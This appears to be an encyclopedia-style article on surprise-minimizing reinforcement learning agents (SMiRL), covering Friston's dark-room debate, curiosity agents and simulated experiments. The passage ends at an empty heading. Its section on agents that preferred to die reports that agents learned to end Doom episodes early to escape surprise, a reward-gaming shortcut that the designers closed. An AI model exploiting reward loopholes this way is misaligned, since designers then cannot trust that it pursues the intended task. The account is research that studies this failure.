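# Surprise-minimizing reinforcement learning agents and what they show about prediction-driven behavior

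## Surprise, entropy and the dark room objection

A surprise-minimizing agent is a computer program that learns by trial and error and earns more reward the more predictable its experience is. Such agents often learn to hold things steady in simulated worlds that change on their own, and often stand still in calm ones. The idea comes from the neuroscientist Karl Friston, who proposed that living things survive by keeping themselves in unsurprising states. Critics replied that such a creature ought to shut itself in a dark room. The agents are also relevant to whether an AI system trained to predict the world might start acting to make the world easier to predict.

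### Surprise and entropy

In information theory, the surprise of an event is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model assigned to it before it happened. The term refers to this quantity, not to a feeling. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. An event of probability 1/2 carries 1 bit of surprise, an event of probability 1/8 carries 3 bits, and a certain event carries none. The surprises of independent events add up, so three heads in a row from a fair coin, which have probability 1/8, carry 3 bits, one for each toss. An event that was assigned probability 0 carries infinite surprise.

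Entropy is the average surprise of a distribution, with each outcome's surprise weighted by its probability, or H = −Σ p log₂ p. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because each head brings only 0.15 bits of surprise and the occasional tail brings 3.3. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, proved that, apart from the choice of unit, no other formula meets three requirements: the measure changes continuously with the probabilities, grows with the number of equally likely options, and stays the same when one choice is broken into two successive ones. Entropy is zero only if one outcome is certain and highest when all outcomes are equally likely, so it measures how spread out a distribution is. The states that an agent passes through also form a distribution, and its entropy is low when the same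 few states keep recurring.

Average surprise equals entropy only if the observer's model is right. If the coin is fair but the model gives heads a probability of 9/10, the surprise is 0.15 bits for heads and 3.3 bits for tails. The average is then about 1.7 bits, although the coin's entropy is still 1 bit. Correcting the model removes the extra 0.7 bits. To get below 1 bit, the observer has to change what it observes, for example by bending the coin so that it favors one side or by walking away.

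### Agents, rewards and the lure of noise

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns from the consequences of its actions. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as the arrangement of blocks on a game board, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each state, and training adjusts the policy so that it collects more reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines the value of a state as the total reward the agent can expect from that state onwards. An effective agent considers this total as well as the next reward, so it can learn to accept a poor reward now for better ones later. The interaction often falls into episodes, such as plays of a game or trips through a maze (Sutton and Barto,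 *Reinforcement Learning*).

Usually the reward comes from outside the agent, as a game score does. Sutton and Barto place the computation of reward in the environment so that the agent cannot change it arbitrarily. An intrinsic reward loosens that rule. It is computed only from the agent's own experience, so the agent can raise it simply by changing what it experiences. Intrinsic rewards are meant to work this way, but this also causes problems.

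Intrinsic rewards usually favor novelty. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, gave their agents a network that predicted what each action would lead to, and set the reward equal to the surprise of the actual outcome. They removed every other reward, including game scores, along with the signal that an episode had ended, and ran the agents in 54 environments, 48 of them Atari games. With one way of encoding the screen, the agents scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games. In Breakout, a game of knocking bricks out of a wall with a ball, losing the last life restores the full wall. The agent has seen that wall many times and can predict it well, so losing the last life earned little reward and the agents learned to stay alive.

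Novelty also helps when an outside reward is rare. Burda and colleagues built a nine-room maze with a single reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents trained with only that reward never found it, while those that also had the curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time.

Rewarding an agent for surprise works poorly when the world contains real randomness. An agent with a perfect model of its surroundings gets no reward from a corridor it has fully learned, because it knows exactly what comes next. But a television that jumps at random between eight channels still gives it 3 bits of reward at every press of the remote, no matter how long it watches. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) argues that the problem arises because the reward does not distinguish ignorance, which more data would cure, from noise that no amount of data can reduce.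 Burda and colleagues tested the problem by putting a television in their maze and giving the agents an action that changed the channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents reached the goal consistently after long enough training.

In a maze experiment from *Curiosity in Hindsight* (2022), random pixels appeared on the screen whenever an agent chose to do nothing. A curiosity-driven agent called BYOL-Explore immediately began choosing to do nothing and kept doing so endlessly. An observer who saw only its movements could have mistaken this novelty-seeking agent for one that was avoiding surprise. A variant with a correction for unpredictable outcomes explored as well with the noise as without it.

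*How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) dates both the method and this problem to papers that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1991. The first remedy, which it dates to the same year, was to reward the agent only for prediction errors that shrink over time, since errors caused by noise do not. Later remedies have been partial. Random network distillation rewards an agent for its error in predicting the output of a fixed network. Because this target has no randomness in it, the method should in principle resist noise. Yet in a test from *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), an agent with this reward spent roughly two to four times as long in the room with the noisy television as an agent trained to reach a goal, and it kept going back after it had found the goal. The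 effect on performance was small, however, with the noise lowering the success rate by about 11% for the agent using random network distillation and by about 8% for the goal-trained agent.

### A creature that avoids surprise

Reversing the sign of the reward gives an agent that seeks the familiar. The motivation comes from Friston's free-energy principle, a theory of how organisms persist. An organism can survive in only a small fraction of the conditions it might fall into, and it drifts towards disorder unless it acts to stay within that range. Surprise averaged over time is entropy, so an organism that keeps its surprise low also keeps its states from spreading out. *Waking and dreaming consciousness*, a 2012 paper on the principle, uses this to link surprise to the resistance to disorder. Free energy is never smaller than surprise, so keeping it low also keeps surprise low.

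An organism can lower its surprise by improving its predictions, through perception and learning, or by acting to change what reaches its senses. Earlier theories of the brain as a prediction machine had covered perception and learning, and Friston added that action also serves to lower surprise.

If animals acted only to minimize surprise, they should look for an empty, unlit room and stay there. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debated this objection as a three-way conversation in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*. Chris Thornton, speaking as the information theorist, argued that surprise depends on the model that supplies the probabilities. If an organism may have any model, he said, then every behavior reduces surprise under some model, and the free-energy theory is true by definition. If the probabilities are instead just the frequencies with which the organism has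 received different sensations, the theory has content, but it absurdly implies that the organism should block its senses, or find the least stimulating place within reach and never move again.

The usual reply is that organisms innately expect food, water and warmth, so a dark room, where these run out, is highly surprising to them. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* gives an inborn aversion to low blood sugar as an example, and treats the objection as a misunderstanding of the word "surprise".

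Friston's reply works well for animals, but it depends entirely on their built-in expectations. If an animal's inherited model gives a probability of 1/100 to an hour of cold and darkness, every such hour brings 6.6 bits of surprise, however long the animal stays, provided the model does not change. An agent that has no inherited model and estimates probabilities by counting what it has met so far finds the room less surprising the longer it stays. Once 99 of its last 100 steps have been dark, the next dark step brings about 0.01 bits. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) make the same point about reinforcement learning in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*. They argue that Friston's answer relies on expectations that belong to a species, and that a reward without preferences has no such expectations.

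An example Thornton offered in the debate shows how much a surprise-minimizing agent's behavior depends on its model. He imagined four camera robots at a football match, all built to minimize surprise but each with its own way of assigning probabilities. Each has a pink blob in the corner of its picture. One robot takes its probabilities from the statistics of the image, so it treats blobs as normal and does nothing. Another has a model that makes untextured patches of color improbable, and it wanders the stadium until it finds a tartan flag to look at. A third understands football, recognizes the blob as a pink elephant on the pitch, and flees. The fourth crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the blob's edges. An observer who knew only the robots' shared objective could predict almost nothing about what any of them would do.

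Friston answered that evolution, or a designer, selects among models, and that for a given environment one model has the lowest free energy. He accepted some circularity in this, which he compared to the circularity in saying that the fit survive. He also pointed out that some dark-room creatures exist, such as animals adapted to life in caves. Andy Clark, the philosopher of the three, granted most of this but doubted that the principle could pick out one optimal inhabitant of, say, a wood that many species share. He also thought that much of what is distinctive about human minds might owe more to accidents of history than to a general drive to minimize surprise.

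Thornton expected computer simulations to settle the matter eventually. Surprise-minimizing agents are simulations of roughly the kind he had in mind, though they test only one side of the argument. In *SMiRL*, Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019) trained an agent whose expectations came only from the states it had already visited, and they accepted that in a static world it might find a trivial way to keep its entropy low. Animals have expectations that such an agent lacks, so it cannot refute a theory about them, but it can show how much useful behavior the drive to minimize surprise produces on its own and in which environments that drive leads to the dark room.

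### Rewarded for predictability, or scored on accuracy

Experiments can directly show what an agent does when it is rewarded for predictability, because the designer chooses the reward and then watches the behavior. It is a separate question whether a system trained only to make accurate predictions acquires a similar incentive without anyone building it in.

A surprise-minimizing agent is easy to confuse with a predictor, meaning any system trained to make accurate predictions, because the agent's reward is the logarithm of the probability that its model gave to what happened, and predictors are commonly scored on the same number. Training the agent changes its actions, and through them the events, whereas training a predictor ordinarily changes only the probabilities it assigns. A weather model trained on fifty years of records can improve its score only by forecasting better, because its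 forecasts cannot change past weather. In the coin example, training a predictor can remove the 0.7 bits that come from a bad model, but not the remaining bit.

That barrier holds only as long as the predictions don't affect the outcomes. A forecast that a bank will fail can cause depositors to withdraw their money, and a system that recommends videos influences what its users watch next. When predictions affect events, some predictions make the world easier to predict than others do, and training could in principle favor them. Whether it does depends on details of the training. Experiments on surprise-minimizing agents don't address those details, because the agents were rewarded for predictability from the start.

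## What the surprise-minimizing reward asks for

SMiRL (surprise minimizing reinforcement learning) is a method that Berseth and colleagues first posted in December 2019 and presented in 2021 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. It combines a density model with a policy. The density model is a running estimate of how likely each state is, given the states the agent has visited so far in the episode. The policy learns over many episodes to reach states that have high probability under the density model.

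### From entropy to a reward

SMiRL is meant to keep the agent's states from spreading out, so the natural quantity to minimize is the entropy of the state at each step, summed over the episode. The agent doesn't know the true distribution of states its policy leads to, so it can't compute that entropy, but it can compute how surprising each state is under its own density model.

Let d be the true distribution of the state at some step, taken over many episodes with the same policy, and let p be the model's distribution. Then

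average of −log p(s) = H(d) + Σ d(s) log [d(s) / p(s)]

The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the cost of having the wrong model. For the observer who expected a fair coin to land heads nine times in ten, it was the extra 0.7 bits. It can't be negative. Since log x is never more than x − 1, the sum Σ d(s) log [p(s) / d(s)] is never more than Σ [p(s) − d(s)] over the states that can occur, and this is at most zero because d adds up to 1 and p to no more than 1. Average surprise is therefore at least as large as entropy. Adding up the steps gives

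Σ H(s_t) ≤ Σ E[−log p_{t−1}(s_t)]

where E stands for the average and p_{t−1} is the model fitted to the states before s_t. Hugessen, Creus Castanyer and colleagues (2024), in *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, restate this bound and take the reward directly from it. Making the right-hand side as small as possible is the same as maximizing the sum of

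r_t = log p_{t−1}(s_t)

so the agent's reward at each step is the log-probability that its model gave to the state it has just reached.

The inequality assumes a model chosen independently of the state it scores, whereas SMiRL fits the model to states from the same episode. Suppose a coin toss at the start of each episode puts the agent in one of two sealed rooms. Across episodes, the agent's location at any step has an entropy of 1 bit. But within an episode, the model soon assigns nearly all its probability to the room the agent is in, and surprise drops well below 1 bit. The reward therefore favors repetition within an episode, and an agent that stayed in one place during each episode could do well even if that place changed every time.

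### One episode, step by step

Berseth and colleagues treat each episode as one lifetime. Training runs as follows:

1. The episode begins in some initial state, which is the only entry in the agent's history.
2. The program fits the density model to the history.
3. The policy chooses an action, and the world moves to a new state.
4. The agent receives the log-probability of that state under the model as its reward.
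5. The program adds the new state to the history and goes back to step 2.
6. When the episode ends, a reinforcement learning algorithm uses the recorded states, actions and rewards to improve the policy. The program then throws the history away and starts a new episode.

The program has to score each new state before refitting the model to include it. Otherwise, refitting would already have raised the state's probability, however strange the state was.

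Because the history is discarded, the agent starts each episode with almost no expectations about which states are normal. The policy carries over, so the agent can still use what it learned in earlier episodes about which actions lead to calm states. In one walking task, Berseth and colleagues filled the density model with examples of walking before the episode began. This gave the simulated robot something like the inherited expectations that Friston attributes to animals.

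### Four kinds of weather and a house

Berseth (2020), in *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, illustrates the method with an agent that builds a house to escape changing weather. A small numerical version shows how the reward works. Say there are five possible states: sun, rain, wind, snow and being indoors. The density model starts with an empty history and gives each state the probability

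(visits to that state + 1) / (steps so far + 5)

The added 1 keeps an unvisited state from having probability zero, which would make its surprise infinite. The figures below use natural logarithms, so they are in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits.

| Ten steps | Surprise in steps 1–2 | Surprise in steps 3–10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All indoors | 2.7 | 4.2 | 6.9 |
| Two different weathers, then eight steps indoors | 3.4 | 8.0 | 11.4 |
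| All outdoors, with the four weathers occurring 3, 3, 2 and 2 times | 3.4 | 13.6 | 17.0 |

The last row assumes the weather differed between the first two steps. An agent that starts outdoors can't get the 6.9 nats in the top row, but going indoors after two steps saves it 5.6 nats compared with staying outdoors.

The agent has to accept a worse reward at first. When it steps inside at step 3, it has never been indoors, so its model gives that state a probability of 1/7, and the surprise is 1.9 nats. Staying outdoors would have been less surprising on average. If all four weathers are equally likely, there is an even chance of one the agent has already seen, at 1.3 nats, and an even chance of a new one, at 1.9, which averages 1.6. An agent that looked only one step ahead would stay outdoors. But each step indoors makes the next one less surprising, and by step 10 the surprise of being indoors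 is only 0.6 nats.

Berseth describes two ways for the agent to earn reward. It can go to states that are already familiar, or it can go to states that will change its model so that later states are more familiar. He attributes the complex behavior of SMiRL agents to the second way. Berseth and colleagues built one of their test worlds, HauntedHouse, around this choice. Enemies pursue the agent, and it must accept more surprise early on to reach a room they can't enter.

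The reward doesn't favor shelter itself, since ten steps of unbroken sunshine would also total 6.9 nats. Furutanpey and Dustdar note that in a maze that never changes, surprise minimization reduces to standing still, and any way of standing still will do. The house is valuable only because the weather outside keeps changing and the agent can't stop it.

The total surprise in this example has two parts, one from the variety of states the agent visits and one from having to learn how frequent they are. In the outdoor run, the visitation entropy is 1.37 nats, so variety accounts for 13.7 of the 17.0 nats over ten steps, and the rest comes from learning. In the indoor run, the visitation entropy is zero, so all 6.9 nats come from learning. The learning part grows slowly as episodes get longer. A hundred steps indoors would total 15 nats, and a hundred steps outdoors with the weathers evenly divided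 would total 147.

### Why the policy must see the model and the clock

Whether going indoors is worthwhile depends on more than the current weather. Suppose the agent has spent eight steps outdoors and met each weather twice. Going in for the last two steps would add 4.5 nats of surprise, while staying out would add about 3.0 if those steps bring different weathers. Staying out is therefore the better choice after eight steps outdoors, whereas going in was better after two, even if it is raining both times.

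SMiRL's rewards depend on the history as well as the current state. This is a problem for standard reinforcement learning algorithms, which assume that the current state contains everything relevant to future rewards. Berseth and colleagues therefore give the policy the current state, the density model's parameters and the current time step. These summarize the history well enough for the usual algorithms to apply. Hugessen and colleagues also give the policy the model's parameters, which they process with a separate neural network.

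In the weather example, the counts show how many steps have passed. Most density models store averages, which don't show this. If a square on a game board has been full half the time, that average may come from two observations or two hundred. Seeing the square full once more would raise the average to two thirds in the first case and to just over 0.502 in the second. The policy therefore needs the time step to anticipate how much a new state would change the model.

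The agent can also use the time step to work out how much of the episode is left, since SMiRL episodes have a fixed number of steps. The fixed length also prevents the agent from ending an episode early to improve its total reward. This would otherwise be possible when states are discrete, because the log of a probability is never positive, so each extra step either lowers the total or leaves it unchanged.

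Work on the opposite goal also shows how much history matters. In *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022) studied agents that try to spread their visits as evenly as possible. In one example, an agent starts between two rooms with just enough steps to visit both. If it sees only its current position, its best option is to choose a room at random whenever it is in the middle. Its visits are then perfectly even when averaged over many episodes, but in some episodes it visits one room twice and misses the other. An agent that remembers where it has been can visit both rooms every time. Mutti and colleagues proved that some policy with memory is always optimal for evenness within a single episode, while policies without memory generally fall short. They also proved that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, meaning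 that no known method solves every case efficiently. SMiRL's short summary of the history is easier to handle than the full record, but training on it doesn't guarantee the best possible policy.

### Rewards for pictures and for moving bodies

A game screen or a robot's body has too many possible states to count, so Berseth and colleagues mostly used simple density models that treat each part of the state as independent of the others.

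Their version of Tetris, the game of fitting falling blocks into rows, has a board four squares wide and ten high. Each square is either full (s_i = 1) or empty (s_i = 0), and the model keeps one number per square, θ_i, its estimate of how often that square is full. This is a Bernoulli model, and the reward is

r = Σ [s_i log θ_i + (1 − s_i) log(1 − θ_i)]

If a square has been full nine times in ten, finding it full again lowers the reward by 0.1 nats, and finding it empty lowers it by 2.3. If each of the board's 40 squares had been full half the time, any arrangement would lower the reward by 27.7 nats at every step. If each had been full only one time in twenty, an empty board would lower it by about 2. The formula has no term for rows or the game's score, but the reward is therefore higher when the board keeps looking the same. New pieces keep arriving, so this is hard to achieve unless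 the agent clears rows.

Joint angles and pixel brightness can take any value in a range, so for these Berseth and colleagues used a Gaussian model, the familiar bell curve. The model keeps a mean μ_i and a standard deviation σ_i for each measurement. Leaving out a constant, the reward is

r = −Σ [log σ_i + (s_i − μ_i)² / (2σ_i²)]

The Gaussian reward has no upper limit. It uses the logarithm of a probability density, which can be greater than 1, so the reward can be positive. With a Bernoulli model, the best possible reward is zero, for an outcome that was certain. When a measurement is exactly at its mean, it contributes −log σ_i to the Gaussian reward, which is 2.3 for a standard deviation of 0.1 and 4.6 for 0.01. Each further tenfold reduction adds another 2.3, however small the movement already is. An agent that has stopped a limb from swinging can gain just as much again by removing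 nine tenths of the remaining tremble. A designer has to set a minimum for σ_i to stop this, and a very low minimum may encourage the agent to keep one joint perfectly still while neglecting another.

The formula also penalizes disturbances more heavily after a quiet spell, because the standard deviation is then smaller. A measurement 0.1 away from its mean adds 0.5 nats to the penalty when the standard deviation is 0.1, and 50 nats when it is 0.01. A simulated robot that has been standing almost motionless therefore receives a very large penalty if it falls, even though the reward has no term for falling.

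Treating every pixel as independent is crude, so in some experiments Berseth and colleagues first compressed the state with a variational autoencoder, then fitted the Gaussian model to the result. A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to encode its input as a few numbers and reconstruct the input from them. It needs more data than one episode supplies, so it keeps learning across episodes, while the Gaussian model still starts afresh in each one. Surprise then depends on what the autoencoder has learned to encode, so a change it doesn't encode doesn't lower the agent's reward.

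### Still worlds and predictable worlds

A lamp that switches between on and off at every step is fully predictable to anyone who has learned the pattern, so its next-step uncertainty is zero. But it spends half its time in each state, so its visitation entropy is 1 bit. SMiRL's density model records only how often each state has occurred, not which state follows which, so it gives "on" and "off" a probability of about 1/2 each. The agent therefore receives a surprise penalty of about 1 bit at every step, no matter how long it watches.

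A SMiRL agent would earn more reward by stopping the lamp from flashing. With add-one counts for the two states, ten steps of flashing total 11.4 bits of surprise, while ten steps with the lamp stuck in one state total 3.5. Over a hundred steps, the totals are 103 and 6.7. An accurate forecaster would gain nothing from stopping the lamp, because it already predicts each flash perfectly. The entropy bound is also very loose here. If every episode starts with the lamp on, its state at each step is certain, so the summed entropy is zero while the summed surprise keeps growing.

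*Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar pair of alternating states to distinguish its method from SMiRL. The method is meant to produce robots whose movements people and other robots can anticipate, so it penalizes the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about each next state given the states before it. A robot that paces back and forth on a fixed schedule has an entropy rate of zero. To make the penalty easier to learn, the method replaces it with a substitute that counts only the randomness in how the world responds to an action. In a fully deterministic world the substitute is zero for every policy, so it gives the agent no reason to stand still, whereas SMiRL's reward would still favor staying in one place.

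Over a long run that has settled into a steady pattern, next-step uncertainty is never greater than visitation entropy, because knowing the past can't make the next state harder to predict on average. An agent that keeps its visitation entropy near zero therefore makes its world easy to predict. But a world that is easy to predict can still have high visitation entropy, as in the lamp example.

The same distinction exists among rewards for seeking novelty. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) separates rewards for the entropy of a forecast from rewards for the entropy of the states visited over time. The curiosity-driven agents of Burda and colleagues would soon stop earning reward from a flashing lamp because they would learn to predict it. Berseth points out that this kind of curiosity and SMiRL are therefore not exact opposites. Curiosity uses a model of how states follow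 each other, while SMiRL uses a model of how often they occur, so a single agent can combine them. It could be rewarded both for learning how its world works and for keeping that world in a few familiar states.

This difference limits what SMiRL agents can show about predictors. When such an agent stops part of its world from changing, it may have removed real randomness or only a regular pattern that a good predictor could already predict. In the weather example, the agent and a predictor would both benefit from going indoors. A forecaster facing four equally likely kinds of weather can't average less than 1.39 nats of surprise per step, but indoors its surprise could fall to zero. In the lamp example, only the SMiRL agent benefits. Its behavior is therefore relevant to predictors only where it reduces uncertainty that better forecasting could not.

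## Experiments in worlds that change on their own

Between 2019 and 2021, Berseth and colleagues tested SMiRL in simulated worlds where things go wrong unless the agent acts. Blocks pile up, enemies throw fireballs, and a treadmill carries a robot backwards. The agent's only reward was the log-probability of each new state under its density model. The researchers then judged its behavior by measures not used in training, such as games lost or falls.

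The experiments included two kinds of novelty-seeking agent for comparison. One used random network distillation (RND), and the other used the intrinsic curiosity module (ICM), which rewards an agent for errors in predicting the results of its own actions. Another agent was trained on the true reward for each task, to see how well direct training could do.

### Tetris

Each piece covered three squares of the 4-by-10 Tetris board. An agent that never clears a row can place at most 13 pieces before it runs out of room. To keep playing indefinitely, an agent has to clear three rows for every four pieces, because four pieces fill 12 squares and a row holds four.

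Clearing rows also lowers surprise under the Bernoulli model. If an agent repeatedly fills the board evenly from bottom to top and starts again with an empty one, the bottom squares are almost always full, the top squares are almost always empty, and the middle ones are full about half the time. Once the model has learned these frequencies, the average surprise is about 20 nats per step. If the agent instead clears rows fast enough to keep every piece in the bottom two rows, and each of those eight squares is full half the time, the average is 5.5 nats.

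Berseth and colleagues trained their Tetris agents in six independent runs with different random seeds. SMiRL agents learned to clear rows. Berseth reports that after 2,000 rounds of training they played almost perfectly and stopped losing, matching the agent trained on the game's own reward. As an episode went on, the density model increasingly predicted blocks mainly in the bottom row. The ICM agent built increasingly varied patterns of blocks instead of clearing them, and its scores got worse as training continued.

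The choice of Tetris helped the agent score well, because a good player also keeps the board low and repetitive. In a game that awarded points for building many different structures, the same intrinsic reward would work against a high score.

### Fireballs and a haunted house

Two of the worlds, TakeCover and DefendTheLine, came from the shooting game Doom. In both, enemies throw fireballs at the agent, which sees the game as screen images. In TakeCover, new enemies keep appearing, and the researchers measured how much damage the agent took. The SMiRL agent learned to dodge the fireballs. Its reward has no term for damage, but a fireball exploding in front of the agent changes much of the image, so avoiding fireballs keeps the image more probable under the density model.

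HauntedHouse, where the agent flees from enemies to a room they can't enter, was a harder test. The agent must pass through a series of doors whose positions change each episode, so it faces high surprise for much longer than when it steps indoors to escape the weather.

The agent reached the safe room only when Berseth and colleagues added an exploration bonus, which rewarded novelty. Without the bonus, the agent probably failed to discover the room's benefits. An agent that has never entered the room has no experience of how calm it is, and the reward for avoiding surprise discourages the wandering that would lead there, even though going there may earn more of that reward over a whole episode.

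### A robot that tries not to fall

The remaining worlds used a simulated two-legged robot that moves in two dimensions. Berseth and colleagues trained it with 12 random seeds and measured how often it fell. In Cliff, the robot starts out sliding towards an edge. In Treadmill, it stands on a small moving platform that carries it backwards. In Pedestal, it must balance while random forces push it and objects hit it.

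SMiRL reduced falls in these tasks. On the cliff, the robot learned to brace itself against the ground and stop at the edge. On the treadmill, it learned to jump forward, which kept it on the platform longer. The ICM agents instead jumped off the cliff and rolled around on the treadmill, because falling in many different ways kept giving them new experiences.

The two kinds of reward can also work together. Berseth reports that in Treadmill, an agent that received both the SMiRL and ICM rewards did better than one that received only the SMiRL reward. Curiosity about how its body responds can help the robot find a movement that works, and the reward for familiar states then encourages it to keep using that movement.

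### Measuring how unstable a world is

Berseth and colleagues picked these worlds because they expected them to be unstable, and they proposed a measure, the relative entropy gap, to check. It compares the visitation entropy H of a novelty-seeking RND agent, a SMiRL agent and an agent that acts at random:

gap = (H_RND − H_random) + (H_SMiRL − H_random)

The first bracket is the variety an agent can add by seeking it, and the second, normally negative, is the variety an agent can remove. In a calm world, random actions produce little variety, so an agent can add a lot and remove little, and the gap should be positive. In an unstable world, random actions already produce a wide spread of states, so the gap should be negative.

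In Tetris, the entropies over three training runs were 18.6 for RND, 17.1 for random play and 5.2 for SMiRL. Compared with random play, seeking novelty added 1.5 and avoiding it removed 11.9, which gives a gap of −10.4. The random agent encountered almost as much variety as the novelty-seeking one.

Both Doom scenarios also had negative gaps, although the paper's two tables of entropy figures don't fully agree. The gap for TakeCover works out to −8.5 from one table and −6.1 from the other, because the RND term has opposite signs in the two tables. The gap for DefendTheLine is about −43.5 in both. Among the Atari games, RiverRaid had a slightly positive gap, 0.3 in one table and 1.1 when recalculated from the other.

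In RiverRaid, the player flies a plane up a river, and the scenery scrolls by no matter what the player does. A likely reason for the missing gap is that the agent can't do much about the scrolling. An agent can lower its surprise by stabilizing the world only if it has some control over what causes the change.

The gap is also a weaker test of instability than it appears, because one of its terms is SMiRL's own result. For example, in a maze of 100 rooms where nothing moves except the agent, random wandering might cover 20 rooms evenly, which gives an entropy of 3.0 nats. A novelty-seeker that covers all 100 evenly has an entropy of 4.6, and a SMiRL agent that stands still has an entropy of zero. The gap is then 1.6 − 3.0 = −1.4, which has the same sign as in Tetris even though the maze is stable. A more direct test would be to let the agent do nothing and measure how quickly the states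 spread out.

Critics have focused on the choice of worlds rather than the measure. Furutanpey and Dustdar argue that SMiRL avoids becoming inactive only because its designers limited it to environments that change on their own. Berseth and colleagues accept that limit in the title of their paper's final version, which refers to "unstable environments".

### The agents that preferred to die

A more serious complication, described in an appendix to the paper, is that SMiRL agents in Doom learned to end the episode as quickly as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting state. Berseth and colleagues therefore trained the agent in god mode, a setting in which fireballs could still hit it but couldn't end the episode by killing it. In Tetris, they used soft resets, which emptied the board when the agent lost but let the episode continue, so the agent couldn't escape further surprise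 by losing. Berseth's 2020 account of the experiments for a general audience mentions neither change.

The density model starts afresh in each episode, so the starting state isn't familiar to it in the way that a repeated state is. But ending an episode early also spares the agent the penalties of later steps, and in Tetris this incentive can be strong. On a ten-row board, an agent that stacks every piece in the same place can lose in about six moves. Even if the penalty for each move were 27.7 nats, as it would be with a fifty-fifty guess about every square, the total would be 166 nats. Keeping the board low for a hundred moves at 5.5 nats each would bring the total to 550, so the agent would do better to lose quickly if losing ended the episode.

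Curious agents learned to stay alive in Breakout because dying returned them to the familiar start of the game, which offered little novelty. That same familiarity can encourage a surprise-minimizing agent to die.

The agents developed stabilizing behavior unaided only in the sense that nobody rewarded them for clearing rows or dodging fireballs. In Doom, the agent learned to dodge only after the designers made it unable to die. When it could die, it learned to do that instead, because dying was an easier way to lower surprise. It would also be wrong to call the dodging self-preservation, since an agent that couldn't die was avoiding only the disturbance on its screen.

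The researchers' use of fixed-length episodes is reasonable. The early exit was a product of the training setup, since no animal returns to a familiar starting point when it dies. In Friston's theory, death takes an organism out of its usual states for good. A fixed-length episode is closer to that situation than one the agent can end early, because the agent has to live with the results of its actions. On this view, the researchers removed an artificial exit and left the agent to work out how to keep its world stable.

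The experiments support the claim that surprise minimization can produce stabilizing behavior in a world without an exit, but they don't show that a surprise-minimizing agent will try to continue existing. Many practical tasks have exits, such as finishing a job early or closing a connection, and the Doom result suggests that such an agent would use them.

The humanoid results are stronger on this point. If a fall ends the episode, the robot may have an extra reason to stay upright, because the Gaussian reward can be positive at every step in a very steady pose and a fall would cut it off. Berseth and colleagues therefore also ran the humanoid tasks with episodes of fixed length, so that falling didn't change the number of steps for which the robot received rewards or penalties. SMiRL still reduced falls in Cliff and Pedestal, so the robot's stability in those tasks didn't depend on how ending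 an episode early affected its reward. The learning algorithm had difficulty with Treadmill.

### Predictability as an added reward

Most designers want an agent to do a particular task, so they are more likely to add a preference for predictability to the task reward than to use it alone. The simplest version is

r = r_task + α r_SMiRL

where α sets how much the familiar states count. Berseth and colleagues tried this in Tetris, in both Doom scenarios and in a humanoid walking task, and report that the added term can speed up learning. The walking task included the version that starts with examples of walking in its density model. For an agent that is trying to walk, most surprising states are falls, so the extra term gives it useful information before it has walked well enough to earn much task reward.

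The weight α has to be set correctly. Arnold, Srivastava and colleagues (2021), in *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control*, used SMiRL in a program that sets energy prices for simulated office workers. At each step, which represents one day, the program receives the electricity grid's hourly prices and sets its own, and the workers shift their energy use to save money. The task reward depends on the total cost of the energy. The SMiRL term models each hour's consumption with a separate bell curve and rewards the program when the day's energy use resembles that of previous days.

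With the SMiRL term weighted at about 0.12, the program reached its best task reward after about 50,000 steps, compared with about 110,000 without the term, but the final reward was the same. At weights of 0.25 and above, it settled at a lower reward than without SMiRL, perhaps because it explored too little. At 0.01, the term made no significant difference. The published curves show variation within each stretch of 100 steps but not between independent training runs, so it is hard to tell how reliably the faster learning would recur.

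The world that the agent stabilized here consisted of simulated people. Arnold and colleagues equate low surprise for the agent with little day-to-day change in people's energy use. The agent achieved this partly by pushing consumption into the hours just before the expensive period. Energy use became cheap and consistent, but with large spikes that would be bad for the grid if many buildings did the same. Arnold and colleagues attribute the spikes to a cost that the simulation left out, and say that a different task reward could spread consumption more evenly. Their explanation is plausible, since the task reward didn't penalize spikes. The SMiRL term couldn't correct the omission either, because a spike at the same time every day is unsurprising.

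A later attempt to make an agent more cautious with SMiRL failed. *Of Mice and Machines* (Han, Espinosa and colleagues, 2025) compared eight real mice with simulated ones in an arena where a robot chases the mouse as it tries to reach a reward. The mice and a standard learning agent called TDMPC-2 succeeded at similar rates, 86% and about 80%. But the mice waited near the entrance before setting off in about 28% of their runs, while the standard agent never did. Adding a surprise penalty didn't make the agent wait. It also seemed to cancel some of the benefit of another change that strengthened the agent's memories of being caught.

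Han and colleagues think the penalty on surprise failed because a move from danger to safety can be just as surprising as a move from safety to danger, so the penalty discourages both. The agent waited in about 32% of runs when the researchers combined the stronger memories with a penalty on states in which its possible actions differed widely in expected value. These differences rose sharply when the predator appeared.

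This is weak evidence against SMiRL itself, because the experiment used a substitute for SMiRL's reward. It measured surprise as the error in predicting an internal summary of the next state, whereas SMiRL bases it on how often similar states have occurred in the episode. A predator whose approach was perfectly predictable would therefore cause no surprise in this version. Han and colleagues' printed formula also has the opposite sign to SMiRL's and would reward surprise if applied literally, although their text describes a penalty. Like the energy-pricing study, though, the result suggests that an added preference for predictability can interfere with the task if it applies equally to useful and harmful changes.

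### Paying for information

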